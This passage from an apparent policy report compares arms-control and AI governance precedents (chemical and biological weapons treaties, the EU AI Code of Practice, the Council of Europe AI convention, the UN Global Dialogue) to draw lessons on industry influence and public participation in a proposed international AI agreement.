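The final text sorts chemicals into three lists, each with a quantity above which a plant must be declared. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War but is now used to make plastics, so plants have to declare it only if they make more than 30 tonnes a year, and small laboratories never have to deal with the inspectors over it.

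A separate annex protects confidential information. Inspectors may collect only the information they need, staff sign secrecy agreements, and a special commission hears disputes between states and the inspectorate over leaks. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover equipment or keep inspectors out of a room, but must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. Inspectors later began using analytical instruments in a "blinded" mode, which shows whether a sample contains relevant chemicals but not what else is in it. The trusted data centres proposed for AI would follow the same principle.

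The chemical companies had commercial reasons to help. Few wanted to make chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricted trade in listed chemicals with countries that stayed out, so American producers stood to lose customers if the United States did not join. But frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could accept a licence much as the chemical companies accepted inspections, but the halt MIRI proposes would take away the product they are trying to sell.

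Industry support for a treaty does not guarantee that national law will apply it in full. When the United States joined the convention, it barred inspectors' samples from leaving the country for analysis, and Congress let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Companies that lose an argument in treaty talks could seek similar exceptions in national law.

### The failed biological weapons protocol

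The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no verification measures. Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that negotiations on a protocol to strengthen it began in 1995 and collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Any one of the 56 participating countries could have blocked the draft, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

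The main American drug-industry association supported annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations. It opposed visits to sites that were not under suspicion, because it thought the risk to trade secrets outweighed the benefit of the visits. A badly handled visit to a Pfizer facility in 1994, which the State Department had arranged, had added to its opposition.

Companies also pressed for more "managed access", which lets a host limit what inspectors see. This reduced the risk to businesses but also made inspections less likely to catch violators. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, could then tell the other delegations that the draft would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would also put national security and confidential business information at risk (USINFO, 2001).

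Mahley denied that drug-industry lobbying had decided the matter, and there is some reason to believe him. NTI notes that an American review had found 37 serious problems with the text, and officials wanted to protect their own biodefence research as well as companies' secrets. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Industry probably did not cause the protocol's rejection, but it helped to weaken the inspections and gave the government one of its arguments against them.

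Biology was also harder to inspect. A chemical weapons plant needs equipment for handling toxic and corrosive substances, but Mahley argued that any large biology laboratory could prepare a biological weapon. He later complained that many states had treated the chemical convention as a model for the protocol, according to Dando and Whitby (2025). An AI agreement would face both situations, because a data centre with 10,000 chips is conspicuous, like a chemical plant, but research into better algorithms could happen in almost any office. The chemical precedent therefore supports MIRI's limits on hardware more than its limits on research.

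After the talks collapsed, the Washington think tank CSIS invited more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections at biological facilities. Their participation showed that company experts were willing to work on the problem, but there was no longer a protocol for them to improve.

### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The most useful record for AI itself is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Euronews (2025) reported that 13 experts appointed by the European Commission began drafting it in September 2024, with about 1,000 participants able to comment. The participants came from industry, civil society and academia, and experts chaired four working groups. The Commission also invited public bodies from around the world as observers.

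The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) discloses that its drafters gathered comments through a survey, working-group meetings and separate workshops for model providers. There was a case for the separate workshops, since only the providers could explain how a testing rule would work inside their companies.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that tech companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and used them to weaken the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential lobby paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission objecting to the code. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) said the Commission was giving a few leading American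 companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

The European Commission said its AI Office guaranteed all participants access to information and the chance to "contribute meaningfully". This does not answer the complaint, because a few companies can still get extra meetings to argue about documents that everyone receives.

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, says in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that the final code contains "important concessions" to model providers. He also thought that members of parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the compromise leaves fundamental rights off the list of systemic risks that every developer must assess, but requires developers to also list other risks their model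 might pose.

Industry was unhappy too. Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog, said the drafting "went off track early in the process", and Meta refused to sign the finished code in July 2025. Meta's refusal shows that a company may still reject a text that was softened at its demand. Complaints from both camps do not prove that the result was balanced.

### What companies and their employees accepted in 2026

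Employees asked for international action before most of their employers did. In late July, 1,134 people at leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

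The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a pause. Someone could sign it and still oppose every limit in the MIRI draft. But the signatories want governments to develop the means to slow down, and that work would include much of the verification research an agreement needs.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

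1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

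Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and said his company would take a similar approach to evaluators. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include audits and "speed limits" on AI systems improving themselves. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so he might support a licence but not MIRI's halt. He also wants to keep restrictions on chip exports to China. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry responded to his first essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

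The first step is already under way at Anthropic, where six employees of the evaluator METR now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. Another evaluator, SecureBio, has less access and needs permission to publish.

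Reuters had earlier reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept. If Anthropic withholds a model's architecture from evaluators it chose itself, it would presumably object much more to showing Chinese inspectors its training code.

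The White House accord of 29 September, which contains the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is broader but weaker. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Each signatory is expected to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of these measures.

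Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. One company could therefore hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would be keeping their commitments. The accord also sets no limit on training. Nvidia's signature is weak evidence of whether it would accept a chip register, because the four layers of control cover models, not chip sales.

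Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg argued that customers don't want AI agents that disobey them and that companies are liable for harm, so each laboratory has enough reason to slow down when safety requires it. In a post quoted in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), he wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking rivals to do the same. But he supported independent evaluators, and he signed the White House accord two weeks later.

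The Muse delay is evidence that a company will sometimes slow down alone, but it affected only one product, for a few months. Customers can more easily punish a company whose agent deletes their files than one whose agent breaks into a stranger's computers, and no court can make a company pay in full for a catastrophe if the damage exceeds the company's assets. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

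Critics apply the same warning to Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit like MIRI's, which leaves existing models in use, can protect the company that already has the best one. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but Anthropic's interest is a good reason not to let it choose the threshold.

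### Rules against capture

Negotiators should hold technical sessions with companies on measurement, confidentiality and access, but should not discuss thresholds, exemptions or penalties in those sessions. The EU held separate workshops for providers while the scope of its code was still undecided, which left the providers well placed to press for concessions. Companies could submit written evidence on thresholds, like everyone else.

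Governments should publish a list of their meetings with companies and the papers they receive, with genuine trade secrets removed. Meta made its complaint about the EU code in a confidential paper, and critics objected to late access for a few firms. The duty to publish should also cover national delegations, since a company can lobby its own government instead of the negotiators. Donald Trump has consulted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the American delegation would have far more power in treaty talks than a diplomatic mission has when it writes to Brussels.

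A company that wants to keep inspectors away from something should have to offer another way to answer their question. Managed access in the biological protocol protected companies but weakened inspections. The chemical convention's rule on challenge inspections is a better model. For example, a developer that refuses to show its source code could let an agreed program check the code in a sealed data centre.

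Public authorities should choose and pay the evaluators, because Anthropic and OpenAI now choose their own. An independent panel should also rule on disputed redactions. METR can object publicly to a redaction, but readers cannot judge the objection without seeing what Anthropic removed.

Governments should test the industry's figures for costs and error rates before accepting them, through trial inspections at several companies, including at least one that opposes the agreement. They should prepare these visits carefully, given what happened at Pfizer. For every proposed threshold, they should also publish which companies' existing models exceed it and which companies could no longer catch up. Publishing this would not remove the advantage Karpf worries about, but it would let other governments see who gained from the threshold before they agreed to it.

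National laws must then apply to every company above the threshold. Microsoft and AMD could attend the White House meeting without signing anything.

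## Giving affected groups a place in the negotiations

An AI agreement would also affect people who neither run AI companies nor work for governments. Under the MIRI draft, a doctoral student in Nairobi might need approval from the US and Chinese governments for a medium-sized training run, and an engineer in California who once worked on AI might have to answer a Chinese official's questions. The agreement might also save their lives. Neither would have a say in drafting it unless governments included them or someone who speaks for them.

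### Who is affected, and how

| How the agreement affects them | Examples | Clauses that matter most to them |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the risk | Everyone, including people not yet born | Thresholds, verification, conditions for lifting the limits |
| Restrictions | Researchers, developers of open models, workers, users | Research ban, size limits, exemptions |
| Dependence on AI built elsewhere | Countries without frontier developers | Access to models and chips, voting rules |
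| Surveillance or inspection | Data-centre staff, former AI researchers, owners of chip clusters | Interviews, searches, confidentiality, appeals |

Everyone is exposed to the risk, but not equally. A hospital with old software is more vulnerable to an AI cyberattack than a bank with a large security team.

The restrictions would also affect people differently. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, can't recall a model or stop a stranger from training it beyond the MIRI draft's limit, so they may want different rules from those that suit OpenAI or Anthropic. A translator whose job AI threatens might gain from a halt, while an electrician who wires data centres might lose work. Users could keep today's models, but some patients would wait longer for better diagnostic tools.

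Countries that depend on foreign AI already have governments to speak for them. They mostly lack bargaining power, and observer seats for campaign groups would not give them any. People subject to surveillance are easier to overlook, because many would learn only after the agreement was in force that officials wanted to interview them.

### Why being affected should count

In political philosophy, the all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Its appeal is obvious when a few governments impose burdens that fall mostly on other people, but it is harder to apply. Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, pointed out that who is affected by a decision depends on what is decided. Licensing AI development would affect different researchers than halting it, for example, so negotiators can't list the affected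 people before choosing between the two. Goodin concluded that the principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone a say in almost everything.

That conclusion is hardly an exaggeration for an agreement about human extinction. But if all eight billion people had an equal say, the 70,000 or so who attend the top AI conferences would be fewer than one in 100,000 of them. They could not protect themselves against a badly written research ban, even though it would affect them far more than most people.

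Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. This principle helps, but people disagree about what the stakes are. If a halt would prevent extinction, everyone's interest in survival outweighs a researcher's interest in publishing, but if the danger is imaginary, the researcher loses a career without any benefit to others. It therefore makes sense to give researchers a large say in how a ban would apply to them, including what it covers and how they can appeal, but no special say in whether to have one.

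### From reading documents to voting

Governments can let outsiders into treaty talks to very different degrees. The table starts with the weakest right.

| Right | What the holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Read drafts and comment from outside | The working draft of the Council of Europe's AI convention, public from July 2023 |
| Observer status | Attend some meetings | Companies and campaign groups at the convention's plenary meetings |
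| Speaking | Address the delegates | Anti-landmine campaigners at the 1997 Oslo conference |
| Proposing text | Put wording in front of the negotiators | Observers at the Council of Europe's plenary meetings |
| A seat in the drafting group | Work on the wording with governments | Disabled people's organisations in 2004 |
| A vote | Help to adopt or reject the text | Workers and employers at the International Labour Organization |

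Sherry Arnstein drew the best-known ladder of participation in 1969. It ranks citizens' dealings with public authorities from non-participation through tokenism to citizen power. *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long et al., 2024) cites critics who think such ladders reflect the needs of institutions more than those of participants. A formal right can also be worth little in practice, for instance if observers may propose text but receive the draft the night before it is discussed.

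The UN convention on the rights of disabled people is a good precedent for letting affected groups help draft an agreement. In 2003 the committee negotiating it set up a working group of 40 to prepare a text. Governments had 27 seats, non-governmental organisations had 12, and national human rights institutions had one. The organisations chose their own 12 representatives, who came from bodies such as the World Blind Union and the World Federation of the Deaf. The group met for two weeks in January 2004 and produced a draft that became the basis for the negotiations. Governments alone decided on the final text in 2006, but the organisations continued to attend the negotiations and speak at them.

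The convention now has more than 190 parties, which must consult disabled people's organisations about laws that concern disabled people. The organisations with seats in the negotiations still disagreed about schooling. Those representing deaf and blind people wanted to keep the option of specialist schools, while others wanted all disabled children in mainstream schools. Some countries also still failed to ratify the convention. In 2012 the US Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour, five votes short of the required two thirds.

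The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, goes further. Each member state sends four delegates to its annual conference: two from the government, one from the employers and one from the workers. They vote individually, and adopting a convention takes two thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, governments have half the votes and need at least a third of the other delegates to adopt one. Employers have a quarter, so they can block one only if more than a sixth of the government delegates join them.

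A government that loses the vote must still put the convention before its legislature, normally within a year, but it doesn't have to ratify it. The ILO therefore gives workers and employers power over the text while letting each state decide whether to be bound by it.

Its model would be hard to copy for AI. Employers and workers have federations with members, but no organisation can claim to represent everyone who might die in a catastrophe. The United States and China would also be unlikely to share their votes with private groups, since under the MIRI draft they don't share them even with other governments. A drafting seat is more realistic, especially if it covers only certain clauses. Researchers' associations could help write the appeals procedure that the MIRI draft lacks, and trade unions and lawyers' associations could work on the rules for interviews.

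### The Council of Europe opens its doors, then closes them

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the closest test so far, because governments let outsiders into the early work and then excluded them from the drafting. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its convention addresses harms like those caused by Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, in which an automated system led to 400,000 wrongful welfare debts that the government had to cancel, as Tallberg and colleagues describe. Negotiators had far fewer military secrets to protect than they would in talks on inspecting data centres.

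*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) gives the most detailed account, based on documents and seven interviews. In September 2019 the Council of Europe set up an expert committee, CAHAI, to study whether a treaty was feasible. Member states made the decisions, but NGOs, companies and academics could speak, submit papers and join working groups. A consultation in spring 2021 drew 260 responses. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*, civil society observers took part in all the committee's meetings for two years.

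When this stage ended in December 2021, four organisations praised the access they had been given but were unhappy with the result. In AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, they regretted many governments' "clear intention to narrow the scope" of the future treaty.

A new committee, the CAI, took over negotiating the text in 2022. That September the United States, an observer without a vote, proposed a drafting group made up only of potential parties to the treaty, the International Chamber of Commerce reported (ICC, 2023). Any state could eventually join the convention, so the group would be open to the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, which are not members of the Council of Europe. The proposal excluded all NGOs and companies, including those that were observers.

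Accounts differ on whether the committee formally agreed to the drafting group. The official report, the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), records that it agreed in September 2022. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* relays a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the committee made no formal decision, and that the secretariat wrote one into the minutes under American pressure. Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that the United States wanted to stop countries' positions from becoming public.

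Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and the Istanbul Bar Association, wrote to the chair to protest. At the January 2023 meeting they asked for seats in the drafting group or, failing that, permission to sit in silently. Four member states supported letting them follow the drafting more closely. Whatever had happened in September, the committee now openly decided to keep the group closed. At the same meeting it admitted four more organisations as observers.

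The chair offered a compromise. The full committee would meet before and after each drafting session, and observers could propose wording at those meetings. Observers would also receive the new text and the reasons for any changes within days of each session. Formally, this gave them every right in the table except a drafting seat and a vote.

### The draft that Statewatch released

Later in January, Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, published the first version of the treaty, known as the zero draft. It also released comments that governments, companies and campaign groups had submitted on the draft by early September 2022. *The CoE Convention on AI*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), one of the observers, cites a Euractiv report that the United States had opposed publishing the draft. The Council of Europe published a revised version in February.

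The documents showed that the zero draft applied only to AI used by the public sector. Several delegations had asked for companies to be covered too, but the United Kingdom had not. With documents like these, a British campaign group could challenge its government's position while there was still time to change it.

The chair's compromise worked less well than he had promised. *From EU's AI ambitions at risk*, a Euractiv article reposted in June 2023, said that governments had planned four or five informal drafting meetings but only one full meeting before adoption. Hoxtell found that papers from the drafting group were classified, so observers could not show them to their members. The observers also had little time to comment, and they often repeated their written points aloud to make sure someone had noticed them.

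On 4 July 2023, eleven organisations protested again in Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023). They said governments had shut them out of informal as well as formal drafting meetings, although the committee's mandate included strengthening the "meaningful participation of civil society". They also listed eight demands for the text.

Outsiders could still lobby their own governments. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, an American congresswoman, urged the US delegation to promote rules against algorithmic discrimination. A letter hosted by SIIA (2024), a software-industry association, instead asked Secretary of State Antony Blinken to oppose binding standards for private companies. The United States had already been opposing such standards for more than a year.

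### What the final text says about companies and national security

The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The European Union wanted them covered unless a state opted out, while the United States wanted them covered only if a state opted in. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. According to CAIDP, more than 90 organisations and academics backed an open letter calling for equal coverage before the last meeting in March 2024.

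The American side mostly won. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), the convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party must also "address risks and impacts" from all other companies, but it may do so either by applying the convention's main principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice by the time it ratifies.

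Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities are still expected to respect international law. National defence is outside the convention altogether. The convention also excludes most research on AI systems that nobody can use yet, so it would not cover the large training runs that MIRI wants to stop.

The table compares the main demands of July 2023 with the final text.

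| Demand | Final text |
|---|---|
| Cover companies as well as public bodies | Each party chooses how to deal with companies |
| No exemption for national security or defence | Both exempt |
| Mandatory impact assessments | Parties must have measures to assess risks, "as appropriate" |
| A public register of AI systems | A duty to document risks, but no public register |
| Criteria for banning unacceptable uses | Parties must consider whether bans are needed, but the text gives no criteria |
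| Unrestricted remedies | Remedies where international duties require them, consistent with domestic law |
| A role for civil society in oversight | A conference of states, which may hold public hearings |

The organisations got none of these demands in full, but Hoxtell credits them with the article on risk assessment and the reminder that national security work must respect human rights law. Officials also told Hoxtell that NGOs' arguments had changed some negotiating positions, particularly on the report that explains how to interpret the treaty.

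The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The convention that ministers adopted in May 2024 still treated the two differently.

The convention opened for signature that September. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union in May, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

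The European Union and Norway have declared that they will apply the treaty's principles to companies, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". Governments softened the treaty partly to win an American signature. The United States signed under President Biden but has so far not ratified the treaty, and Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely to do so under President Trump.

### Did shutting the observers out weaken the treaty?

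The order of events doesn't support the claim that the treaty is weak simply because governments negotiated it without observers. Many governments already wanted a narrower treaty in 2021, when NGOs were still attending every meeting. The zero draft, written before the drafting group existed, already left out private companies. The final text, which governments negotiated behind closed doors, goes slightly further, since it requires parties to at least do something about the risks that companies create.

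The United States got the closed drafting group it wanted, but it is even harder to blame for the treaty's national security exemption, because it lost that argument within the group. According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments that abuse human rights could not join and then hide behind an exemption. The European Union insisted on excluding it because its member states had demanded the same in the EU's AI Act. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* also links the exemption to the EU's wish to align the two texts.

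Companies were also shut out of the drafting group, but they did well because having powerful governments on their side mattered more than being present. Hoxtell found that companies said little because governments already shared most of their views. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the process, but companies' attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft showed that they had little to fear.

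Excluding observers may still have done harm. They might have exposed a government that said one thing at home and another in Strasbourg, or offered wording that more delegations could accept. Their presence might also have led delegations to move the real bargaining to private dinners. The American threat not to sign would probably have decided the treaty's scope with or without observers, but giving them closer access could have made more difference to details such as the register and the remedies.

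Exclusion did some damage regardless of the result. Observers could not consult the people they were supposed to speak for, and the public could not see which governments had weakened which clauses. The committee had also been told to involve civil society but kept it out of the most important meetings.

### Do observers change treaty texts?

One convention can't show how much observers matter, so it helps to compare several. In *NGO Diplomacy* (2008), edited by Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell, researchers used a common method to study several environmental negotiations. They traced what NGOs did, looked for effects on the text and on governments' positions, and asked what would probably have happened without the NGOs.

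NGOs had a lot of influence on the 1994 convention on desertification, which repeatedly calls for the participation of local people. They had less on the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Environmental groups wanted industrialised countries to cut their emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, but the protocol required an average cut of about 5 per cent by 2008–2012. Powerful countries had much more money at stake in the climate talks. An AI agreement would be more like Kyoto in this respect, so observers would probably have more effect on safeguards and procedures than on the main limits.

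Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2018), in *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, surveyed more than 400 NGOs that worked with five international organisations. They argue that NGOs gain influence by trading useful information for access to officials. The survey relied on NGOs' views of their own influence, which may overstate it. But the argument fits the Council of Europe case, where observers received drafts too late to offer much useful advice.

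Ki and colleagues, a team of master's students in Geneva, interviewed six people from organisations involved in the convention or the EU's AI Act. They found that technical language, lack of money and the influence of companies made participation difficult, but that organisations could still have an effect through public pressure. Six interviews are too few to measure how large that effect is. Some researchers in the internet governance literature they review are more sceptical, and regard meetings of governments, companies and NGOs as more of a performance than a way to make decisions.

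### Who speaks for whom

Governments often object, usually correctly, that nobody elected the organisations asking for seats. The label "civil society" can also be misleading. Ki and colleagues cite a study of the UN's Internet Governance Forum from 2006 to 2019, which found that many participants who described themselves as civil society represented other kinds of interest.

The objection matters more for some rights than for others. A group doesn't need a mandate to point out a loophole in a definition, because delegates can check for themselves. Anyone should therefore be able to read drafts and send comments. An organisation that wants to speak at meetings should publish its funders and say whether it offers expertise or represents members. One that wants a drafting seat should also show that the people it claims to represent chose it.

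The ILO already has a test of this kind. A government must choose its workers' delegate in agreement with the country's most representative unions, if there are any, and the conference can reject a delegate by a two-thirds vote. The test favours people who are already organised. When the ILO negotiated its 2011 convention on domestic workers, few of those workers belonged to unions, and their international network had to work through the unions' delegations. Former AI researchers and the owners of small chip clusters would have the same problem, since no union represents either group.

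Affected groups also disagree among themselves. A campaigner who fears that AI could cause human extinction and a student who wants to publish a better algorithm could both claim a civil society seat, and they would vote against each other on almost every clause. Negotiators should give them separate seats instead of asking for a joint position. Everyone is exposed to the risk, so choosing people at random to represent those exposed may be fairer than choosing an organisation.

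Groups can attend negotiations only if they can afford to. The Council of Europe's observers were mostly European, and in July 2023 groups such as the Nigeria Network of NGOs and Transparência Brasil endorsed the protest from outside, as ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) shows. The UN's disability negotiations had a voluntary fund to help organisations from developing countries attend. Zambia's complaint in November about the UN's AI dialogue suggests that poorer governments need similar help.

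Including these groups would cost little. If an AI agreement copied the disability convention's 12 seats, with two people for each seat and four drafting sessions a year, the cost would be $480,000 a year, assuming $5,000 per person for each session. That is slightly less than the price of sixteen H100 chips in 2025. Governments should pay this into a common fund, and the organisations should choose who receives the money, so that neither an AI company nor a host government can decide which critics attend.

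## Written submissions and citizens' assemblies

Most of the people an AI agreement would affect don't belong to any organisation that could ask for a seat at the negotiations. Negotiators can consult them through an open call for written submissions or a citizens' assembly. In an open call, negotiators publish questions that anyone can answer, which attracts people who already care about the subject. For a citizens' assembly, they choose people by lottery, pay them to study the subject and ask what they recommend. Most of these people would never have replied to an open call.

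### The UN's open call

In the first half of 2026, the UN held a worldwide consultation on how states should govern AI to prepare for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that the General Assembly created along with a scientific panel. The Dialogue does not write treaties or make binding rules, but its consultation is a useful trial of how treaty negotiators might consult people.

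Organisers of an open call have to write the questions, publicise them, translate them, collect the answers, sort them by theme and publish a reply. At every step, they can lose part of what people think.

The UN's form gave respondents up to 300 words to say what would make the Dialogue a success (Centre for Communications Governance, 2026). *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) reproduces other questions. Respondents could pick up to four priorities from the seven themes in the Assembly's resolution, which included human rights, safe AI systems, and capacity-building (helping countries gain the skills and institutions to use and govern AI). None of the themes was a limit on AI development, though respondents could raise missing issues under another question. A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about extinction could both tick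 safety, so a high score for safety is weak evidence of support for a treaty.

The portal stayed open until 30 April, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and the UN also held online and regional meetings. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador and a co-chair of the Dialogue, later acknowledged that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. She thought the regional meetings had worked especially well because of those barriers, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*. An online form also excludes most of the 2.2 billion people without internet access, whom Davies recommends reaching through community organisations. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommended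 explicit targets for a balanced mix of participants, which would let organisers notice gaps in time to fill them.

In June, the United Nations (2026) announced that it had received more than 1,500 written submissions, including some from every regional group. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. The submissions were more geographically balanced than the observers at the Council of Europe, who were mostly European. But Asia and Africa have more than three quarters of the world's people, so a share only a little above half would still under-represent them.

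The submissions contradict each other. The Global South Alliance, in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), asked for agreed "red lines", meaning unacceptable uses of AI. CCIA (2026), an industry association, wanted companies to take part "on equal footing with governments". Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, wanted "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". Accepting her view would mean rejecting the main premise of MIRI's treaty, and sorting the submissions carefully cannot reconcile the two.

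Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to a UN comparison of priorities carried by IT-Online. This is probably the consultation's most useful result for treaty negotiators, because it suggests governments' priorities differ from those of the organisations and individuals who wrote in. It does not show that they differ from the public's, because the respondents were not selected to represent the public.

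### What reached the co-chairs' summary

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva meeting on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Aneja and Gupta report that the United States either did not attend or took little part. The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

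The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: the promise and wider effects of AI, the divides between countries, human rights, and the need for international cooperation. The table compares these areas with what people asked for before and after the meeting. The demands for red lines and precaution come from five civil society coalitions, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026).

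| Request | Who made it | Place in the four areas |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | Governments' first priority | Most of one area and part of another |
| Safety | First priority of most other groups | No area of its own |
| Protection of children | The EU and others | Named under human rights |
| Bans or moratoria on unacceptable uses | Five civil society coalitions | Absent |
| Precaution as the starting point | The same coalitions | Absent |
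| A further Dialogue | More than 500 submissions | Already scheduled |

The subject governments favoured most did much better than the subjects everyone else favoured. However, the co-chairs were looking for agreement, so they had reason to leave out anything that only some participants wanted. This also makes a list of agreed points a poor way to report a consultation, because a demand is left out if a few governments object, whether it came from one person or a thousand.

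Even on human rights, there may be less agreement than there appears to be. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by legal scholars writing in EJIL: Talk!, finds no reference to human rights in the statements from Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. It considers universal access to AI the theme most likely to produce commitments. But giving people access to AI is different from giving them a say in how to govern it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who get a say may decide to restrict access. A consultation on an AI agreement would therefore have to ask people directly about restrictions.

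Nobody outside the process can trace how any submission affected the summary. The Brussels Times' *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes* reported that the EU had asked for explicit attention to child safety. The co-chairs included it, perhaps because of the EU's request, because of the written submissions, or because nobody opposes it. At a meeting in Geneva two days after the Dialogue opened, participants asked how the UN chose contributors and used their input, and some described consultations as "more monologue than dialogue".

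The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They could fix part of this problem with little effort by publishing the main arguments from the submissions, how many people made each one, and why the co-chairs accepted or rejected it.

### Three national consultations

National governments have also had trouble replying to the comments they receive. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia. It sorts the respondents into groups, examines how each government publicised its call and what background material it offered, and looks for evidence that officials used the comments. It then places each government on a scale from informing the public to letting the public decide.

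| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models with downloadable weights | National AI roadmap | Safe and responsible AI |
| Dates | 20 February–27 March 2024 | 29 January–6 February 2024 | 1 June–4 August 2023 |
| Comments | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Comments per million people | About 1 | About 1.4 | About 19 |
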